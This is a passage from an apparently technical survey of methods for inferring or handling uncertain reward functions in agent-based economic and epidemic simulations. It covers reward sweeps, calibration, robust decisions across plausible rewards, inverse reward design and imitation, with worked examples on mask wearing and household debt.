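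Trott and colleagues tested the simulation on later data. Given the states' actual restrictions in early 2021, it explained 54 per cent of the variation in unemployment and 35 per cent of the variation in deaths. This tests the models of disease and employment. Testing the inferred weights would require using them to predict the restrictions.

### When agents respond to one another

When many agents interact, each agent's dynamics depend on what the others do, and sometimes its reward does too. An analyst who leaves out this dependence can infer a reward that fits perfectly but fails after a small change of policy.

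Suppose people choose whether to wear a mask, and the advantage of wearing one is −3 plus 6 times the share of others who do, so people prefer to do what most others do. If they choose according to the softmax formula, there are two stable outcomes, in which 93 per cent or 7 per cent of people wear masks. Two towns with identical residents could therefore settle at different outcomes. An analyst who ignored the influence of others would infer an advantage of 2.6 in the town where most people wear masks and −2.6 in the other, and conclude that the residents had opposite tastes.

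Suppose the government offers residents of the second town a payment worth 1 on this scale for wearing a mask. The analyst predicts that the share will rise from 7 to 17 per cent, and at first it does. But once 17 per cent wear masks, others find it easier to join in, and the share rises to 27 per cent, then 41, and eventually 98 per cent.

The two towns' data alone are not enough to tell which explanation is correct, because different tastes without any social influence fit them just as well. Paying a random half of the residents to wear masks and watching the other half would help. If the unpaid residents also began to wear masks, social influence would be the likely cause.

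Knowing the true reward would not be enough either, because the modeller also needs to know which stable outcome the town will reach. If the agents began training with random choices, about half would wear masks at the start. In this example, that is the tipping point between the two outcomes, so chance would decide which one the simulation reaches. Starting the agents from observed behaviour avoids this problem here, but larger models may have stable outcomes that nobody has found. Trott and colleagues note that listing all the equilibria is hard in general for simulations like theirs, and that there are few guarantees of finding an exact one.

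People's behaviour also depends on what they think others want. Wu, Sequeira and Pynadath (2023) point out in *Multiagent Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Theory of Mind Reasoning* that existing multi-agent methods assumed team members know one another's goals from the start, whereas their method assumes team members work out these goals by watching one another. In a bank run, depositors may withdraw money only because they expect others to do so. A method that assumed depositors knew one another's intentions could wrongly infer from these withdrawals that they dislike saving.

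### Differences between agents and the skill of trained agents

Inferring one reward for all agents uses limited data efficiently. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Swarm Systems* (2016) deliberately covers only groups of identical agents, which is reasonable for many robots. Households differ, however, and the outcome of a debt crisis may depend on a minority with large debts and little savings. A single average reward could therefore describe typical spending well but predict the wrong number of defaults.

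Inferring a separate reward for each household would need far more data than the ECB's survey contains, so the practical choice is to infer rewards for groups. Lee, Rucker and colleagues grouped agents by what they did and what happened to them, which worked because the original model contained three clearly different types. But in the BESSIE results, poor and rich households with the same reward behave differently because they have different options, so this method could easily put them in separate groups with separate rewards. If a reform then raised the incomes of the poor, the simulated households would still act partly as if they were poor. Grouping households by how they respond to similar changes in income or prices would be safer, but it requires interviewing the same households repeatedly.

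Finally, trained agents may be too good at pursuing their reward. Simulated households can live through thousands of crises during training. If the government sends money in every one, they may learn to rely on it and save less. Most real households experience only a few crises and cannot be sure help will come. The simulation would then exaggerate the long-run cost of transfers, even with a correct reward.

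Adding the randomness that the analyst assumed during inference makes simulated choices less optimal, but it doesn't remove the knowledge that agents gained in training. A modeller could instead limit how many crises the simulated households experience before the one under study. This limit is another assumption, which the modeller could check against how much real households saved before and after earlier crises.

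## Other ways to deal with an uncertain reward

Behaviour is often consistent with more than one reward function, and many modellers lack suitable data on behaviour. They can still find out which of their conclusions depend on the reward, and sometimes they can avoid using one.

### Running the simulation under many rewards

A reward sweep repeats a simulation under every reward in a stated set to find which conclusions hold under all of them. The earlier choice between a transfer and a moratorium is simple enough to sweep completely. A household earns 10, owes 4 and suffers a penalty $\kappa$ if it defaults. The government's score is the household's spending, minus 5 if the household defaults.

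| Penalty $\kappa$ | No policy | Transfer | Moratorium |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Below 0.223** | 5 | 7 | 5 |
| **0.223 to 0.405** | 5 | 7 | 8 |
| **0.405 to 0.511** | 5 | 8 | 8 |
| **Above 0.511** | 6 | 8 | 8 |

The transfer beats having no policy by at least 2 points at every value of the penalty $\kappa$, so a modeller can report this without knowing the true value. The ranking of the two policies changes at $\kappa = 0.223$. The modeller should report this threshold too, because readers who know something about debtors can judge whether the real penalty is above or below it. The sweep should also vary the planner's objective, since the ranking no longer changes if the government subtracts 3 for a default instead of 5.

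With learning agents, every entry in such a table requires training. Three values for each of four weights make 81 rewards, and comparing two policies under each reward, with ten random seeds per policy, takes 1,620 training runs. Five values for each weight would take 12,500. *Calibration of Shared Equilibria in General Sum Partially Observable Markov Games* (Vadori, Ganesh and colleagues, 2020) describes training agents to equilibrium again for each candidate setting as "prohibitively expensive".

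A method that needs less computation is to train one decision rule that takes the reward weights as an input. Evans and colleagues did this for a market maker, a trader that continually offers to buy and sell. They trained it on five values of a weight that set how much profit counted relative to market share. The single rule reproduced results that had previously required separate training for each value. But the market maker's customers did not learn. In an economy with many learners, one rule for all weights might make an abrupt change in outcomes look gradual, so a modeller should also train separate agents at a few of the values and compare the results.

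Choosing the set of rewards to test is harder than running the sweep. A narrow range can miss a threshold, while a very wide one would include implausible households, and few conclusions would hold across it. Published estimates are a reasonable starting point. For example, the range that Chen and colleagues cite for the exponent on consumption would exclude the value in *ABIDES-Economist*.

The share of rewards that support a conclusion depends on how the modeller describes the rewards, so it is not the probability that the conclusion is true. If the modeller spreads penalties evenly between 0 and 0.511, the transfer is the better policy in 44 per cent of cases. The modeller could equally describe the penalty as the share of its spending that a household would give up to avoid the consequences of default, and spread these shares evenly between 0 and 40 per cent. This covers the same penalties,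 but the transfer is now better in 50 per cent of cases.

A sweep over weights also cannot reveal that the formula omits something. In the credit-record example, every value of the penalty would lead to the same wrong prediction about a shorter record, and this agreement would make the prediction look robust. The set should therefore include rewards of different forms, and preferably models with different states.

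A modeller can also search the set of plausible rewards for a counterexample instead of covering it evenly. In the framework of Evans and colleagues, the outer layer that adjusts the simulation can search adversarially for settings that lower the agents' total reward. A modeller could adapt it to look for a plausible reward that reverses the ranking of two policies. Finding one would show that the ranking depends on the reward, but an unsuccessful search would be only moderate evidence that none exists.

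### Fitting a hand-written reward to data

Calibration keeps a hand-written reward formula and adjusts some of its numbers until the simulation matches data. It can use aggregate statistics or a survey that each person answered only once, so it is often possible when standard IRL is not.

Singh, Marathe and colleagues (2018), in *Behavior Model Calibration for Epidemic Simulations*, calibrated an influenza model to a survey of 2,168 Americans. The survey asked about 14 precautions, such as washing hands, getting vaccinated and avoiding crowds, and respondents reported 351 different combinations of them. The simulation covers the 77,820 residents of Montgomery County, Virginia. A resident who hears of the outbreak on day $d$ chooses the combination $b$ with the highest value:

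$$V_d(b)=\sum_{i=d}^{D}(1-\text{cost}_b)\,(1-P_i(b))$$

Here $P_i(b)$ is the estimated chance of infection on day $i$, and $D$ is the last day. The cost includes anything that discourages people, such as embarrassment about wearing a mask. Singh and colleagues searched for the 351 costs that would make simulated residents choose each combination as often as the respondents did.

The slowest search method ran 15 simulations in each of 2,000 rounds, or 30,000 in total. Another method fitted slightly better after only 100 rounds. The simulated residents calculate their best choice from a formula. If they had to learn that choice instead, each simulation would also include training.

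In the best result, the shares of residents taking each of the 14 precautions had a mean error of about 0.008. The combinations of precautions matched much less well. Their squared errors add up to about 0.115, the same total as if two combinations were each off by 24 percentage points.

One likely reason is that nothing in the formula differs between residents. Residents who decide on the same day have the same best choice, so the variety in the simulation must come from when they hear of the outbreak. In the survey, the variety presumably came largely from differences between people. This matters for policy because a campaign that informed everybody on the same day would make all the simulated residents take the same precautions.

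The costs also depend on how well each precaution works, which the survey did not measure. Singh and colleagues assumed that the more common a precaution is, the less it protects. Suppose someone is indifferent about wearing a mask and faces a 2 per cent risk of infection that day without one. If the mask lowers the risk to 1 per cent, the implied cost of wearing it is 0.010, but if it lowers the risk only to 1.5 per cent, the cost is 0.005. A wrong assumption about how well masks protect therefore leads to a wrong estimate of the cost people attach to wearing them. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption may be false and use it to demonstrate the method. They also warn that behaviour, disease and interventions change together, so modellers may not be able to infer a model of behaviour once and keep using it.

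Vadori and colleagues calibrated a population of merchants instead of a single reward. Each simulated merchant has a type, which determines how averse it is to risk and how likely it is to be connected to each customer. The merchants share one neural network, which takes a merchant's type as an input. A second learner, the calibrator, adjusts how common the types are until the market matches chosen targets. It learns at the same time as the merchants, but more slowly, so they can adapt to each change. Their method avoids retraining the merchants from scratch for every candidate population, and it outperformed a standard search method.

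This approach suits simulations of households because households also differ from one another. In the debt example, a modeller could use the default rate under a moratorium to fit the shares of households with penalties of 0.2 and 0.3.

Calibration can easily lead modellers to attribute behaviour to the wrong cause. A merchant might trade little because it is averse to risk or because it has few customers, and data on trading volumes alone may not distinguish the two explanations. The two explanations would lead to different predictions for a new trading platform that connected every merchant to every customer.

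The same difficulty affects the experiment in which Evans and colleagues calibrated how rational agents are in a cobweb market, where producers decide how much to make before they know the price. Prices fluctuate more with human participants than they would with perfectly rational ones. Calibrated agents matched the distribution of prices from a laboratory experiment better than either rational agents or the original simulator did. But Evans and colleagues held the reward fixed and attributed the whole discrepancy to limited rationality, although a different reward might have explained some of it.

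Here too, a good fit to behavior under one set of prices and rules is only weak evidence for the reward, so the targets should include, where possible, how people respond when prices or rules change.

### Keeping every reward that fits

An analyst can keep every reward consistent with the data, instead of selecting one, and report the range of predictions. If the indebted household defaulted when there was no policy, its penalty must have been below 0.511, so the first three rows of the table above remain possible.

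A government can choose between the policies without narrowing the set further. The transfer would score at most 1 point lower than the better policy, while the moratorium could score 2 points lower, so the transfer is the safer choice. If other evidence showed that the penalty was at least 0.25, the moratorium would be at least as good as the transfer in every remaining case.

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, develop this approach in general form. If $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of rewards that fit the data and $L(r,x)$ is the loss from decision $x$ when the true reward is $r$, they choose

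$$x^\ast=\arg\min_x\;\max_{r\in\mathcal{R}}L(r,x)$$

The decision can be a public policy, a decision rule or a number to report. In one example, Alice values three kinds of object on a road, and the analyst wants to estimate how much she prefers always steering right to always steering left. The data are one demonstration and five comparisons. Under the rewards consistent with these data, her preference ranges from −0.62 to 1.02. The safest estimate is the midpoint, 0.20, which can be wrong by at most 0.82. An analyst who picked an arbitrary reward from the set could be wrong by as much as 1.64. The true value was 0.39.

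The range includes zero, so the data don't even show which way Alice would rather steer. Reporting only the midpoint would hide this, so a modeller who reports one number from such a calculation should also report the range.

The range also depends on limits the analyst sets in advance. Potential shaping can be arbitrarily large, so the set of rewards that fit is unbounded. Without limits, the worst case under new dynamics can be infinitely bad for every decision.

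Another option is to average over the set, which requires choosing how to weight the rewards. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) proves that weighting all rewards within fixed limits equally favours some decision rules over others, and constructs a weighting that treats all decision rules equally. If the expert follows the softmax formula and visits every state, the average reward under this weighting is proportional to the log of each choice's observed probability. As the discussion of identification showed, this reward only reproduces observed choices, so it predicts that the loss of deposit insurance will not affect saving. This is because the weighting treats positive and negative potentials alike, so having savings is as likely to be a burden as a benefit, and the two cancel out. An economist who knows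 that people value their savings would exclude the negative potentials, and the average would then predict a fall in saving.

Lazzati and Metelli found the same tendency in a simulated grid where they reversed the effect of the direction commands. Agents trained on the average reward mostly tried to repeat the expert's commands, even though those commands now moved them in the opposite direction.

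Estimating the whole set takes a lot of data. *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli, 2023) proves a lower bound on the number of samples needed for problems with a fixed number of steps. When there are many states, the bound grows with the square of their number, so ten times as many states require about a hundred times as many samples.

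Rewards are more uncertain when agents interact. *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Freihaut and Ramponi, 2025) shows that many different sets of rewards can explain the same equilibrium, and that these sets can define different kinds of game. For example, depositors who leave their money in a bank might be people who would never join a bank run, or people who would join as soon as others did.

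The calculation for Alice is fast because the two ways of steering are fixed, and only the value she attaches to them is unknown. After a reform, the agents' behaviour also depends on the reward, so the practical method in a large simulation is to draw a sample of rewards from the set and retrain the agents on each. This is a sweep restricted to rewards that fit the data, and the sample may miss the most extreme results.

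### Treating a written reward as evidence of intent

A hand-written reward contains information about what its author wanted, at least in the situations the author had in mind. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, use it as evidence instead of taking it literally. They assume that a designer with true weights $w^\ast$ is more likely to write down weights $\tilde w$ if these lead to good behaviour in the training environment:

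$$P(\tilde w\,|\,w^\ast)\propto\exp\left(\beta\,w^\ast\cdot\phi(\tilde w)\right)$$

Here $\phi(\tilde w)$ lists the average features of the behaviour that the written reward produces, and $\beta$ is the designer's skill at writing rewards, not the discount factor. The method uses the written weights to infer how probable each possible set of true weights is.

Suppose a government sets a simulation to maximise output and checks the results in an ordinary year, when no firm goes bankrupt. Any weight on bankruptcies would have led to the same policies that year, so the written objective isn't evidence that the government doesn't care about them. In a crisis, policy A gives an output of 100 with five bankruptcies, and policy B gives 97 with none. If the weight on each bankruptcy could be anything from −2 to 2, A is worth between 90 and 110, while B is worth 97.

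A program that takes the objective literally chooses A. So does one that averages over the possible weights, because the average weight is zero. Only a cautious program, which compares the worst cases, chooses B. It would also reject A if the side effect were five promising new industries. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest asking the designer about uncertain cases instead.

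Tests of the method used a simulated robot whose designer had considered dirt and grass but not lava. On new maps with 5 per cent lava, cautious robots using the method entered it less often than robots that followed the written reward literally. The method helped even when the designer's reward had no term for lava, although all the robots did worse if a program first sorted the terrain into the categories the designer knew. The tests used small grids and simple rewards, and the method assumes that designers' errors are random rather than systematic.

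Inverse reward design suits a planner's objective because the government is the authority on what it wants. Equality multiplied by productivity is a good candidate for the method. With two workers, extra coins for the richer one leave this objective unchanged, which its designers may not have intended. Inverse reward design could treat the formula as a rough statement of intent, and the simulation could flag such cases for clarification before acting on it.

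A household reward written by a modeller is different because it describes other people. Inferring what the modeller meant would reveal the modeller's beliefs about households, which may be wrong. The method's caution could also mislead. If the modeller had never considered bankruptcy, simulated households would avoid it because the modeller's intentions were unclear, regardless of what real households do. The method can protect a government that words its own objective carelessly, but modelling households still requires evidence about them.

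### Simulating behaviour without a reward

Imitation avoids the choice of reward by copying behaviour from data. The transfer experiments showed that it can even do better than IRL when both have seen only one regime. But data on what people do in each situation may not show how they would respond if the situation changed.

*Economic World Model* tries to reduce this weakness by learning from data on the same households at two dates. A neural network predicts the change in each household's spending or working hours from changes in its circumstances, then adds it to the earlier value. The network is trained to match both the changes in individual households and the distribution of changes within groups. Individual households' changes, especially in working hours, were still harder to predict than the overall distribution of consumption. The model also had difficulty with sudden turning points,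 such as the start of the pandemic in 2020.

When the researchers supplied the fall in working hours in 2020, the model reproduced the fall in consumption and output and the rise in debt relative to output. This is a useful test of how a shock spreads through the simulated economy, but it takes the fall in hours, an important part of the behavioural response, as given. In another experiment, the simulated government borrowed more at the start of the period. The results matched some short-run responses in an established economic model, including higher consumption and lower investment, but this agreement does not show how real households would respond.

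Imitation also provides no measure of welfare. A simulated government that maximises the well-being of imitated households still needs a formula for that well-being, so the researcher still has to choose a reward, but for the government instead of the households.

Language models can also simulate people without a hand-written reward. The modeller describes a household's circumstances and a new policy in words, and the language model generates a decision. It can respond to policies that no survey covers, including new types of loan, but its response depends on its training and on the wording. A careful modeller would vary both the language model and the wording, as a sweep varies the weights of a reward.

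*Economic World Model* also includes a language model, but as the government. Under an epidemic shock, simulated output was 10.29 per cent higher when the language model could try out tax policies in the simulated economy before choosing one than when it chose directly. This shows that trying out policies helped the language model plan within that simulation, but it does not test whether language models respond to taxes as households do.

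Such a test needs more care with language models than with other methods. The training data may cover Mexico's school subsidy or Boston's school reform, so a language model could reproduce the published results without being able to predict the effects of a new policy. The safest test uses a reform that happens after the training data end, and compares the language model's predictions with those of a conventional model of preferences.
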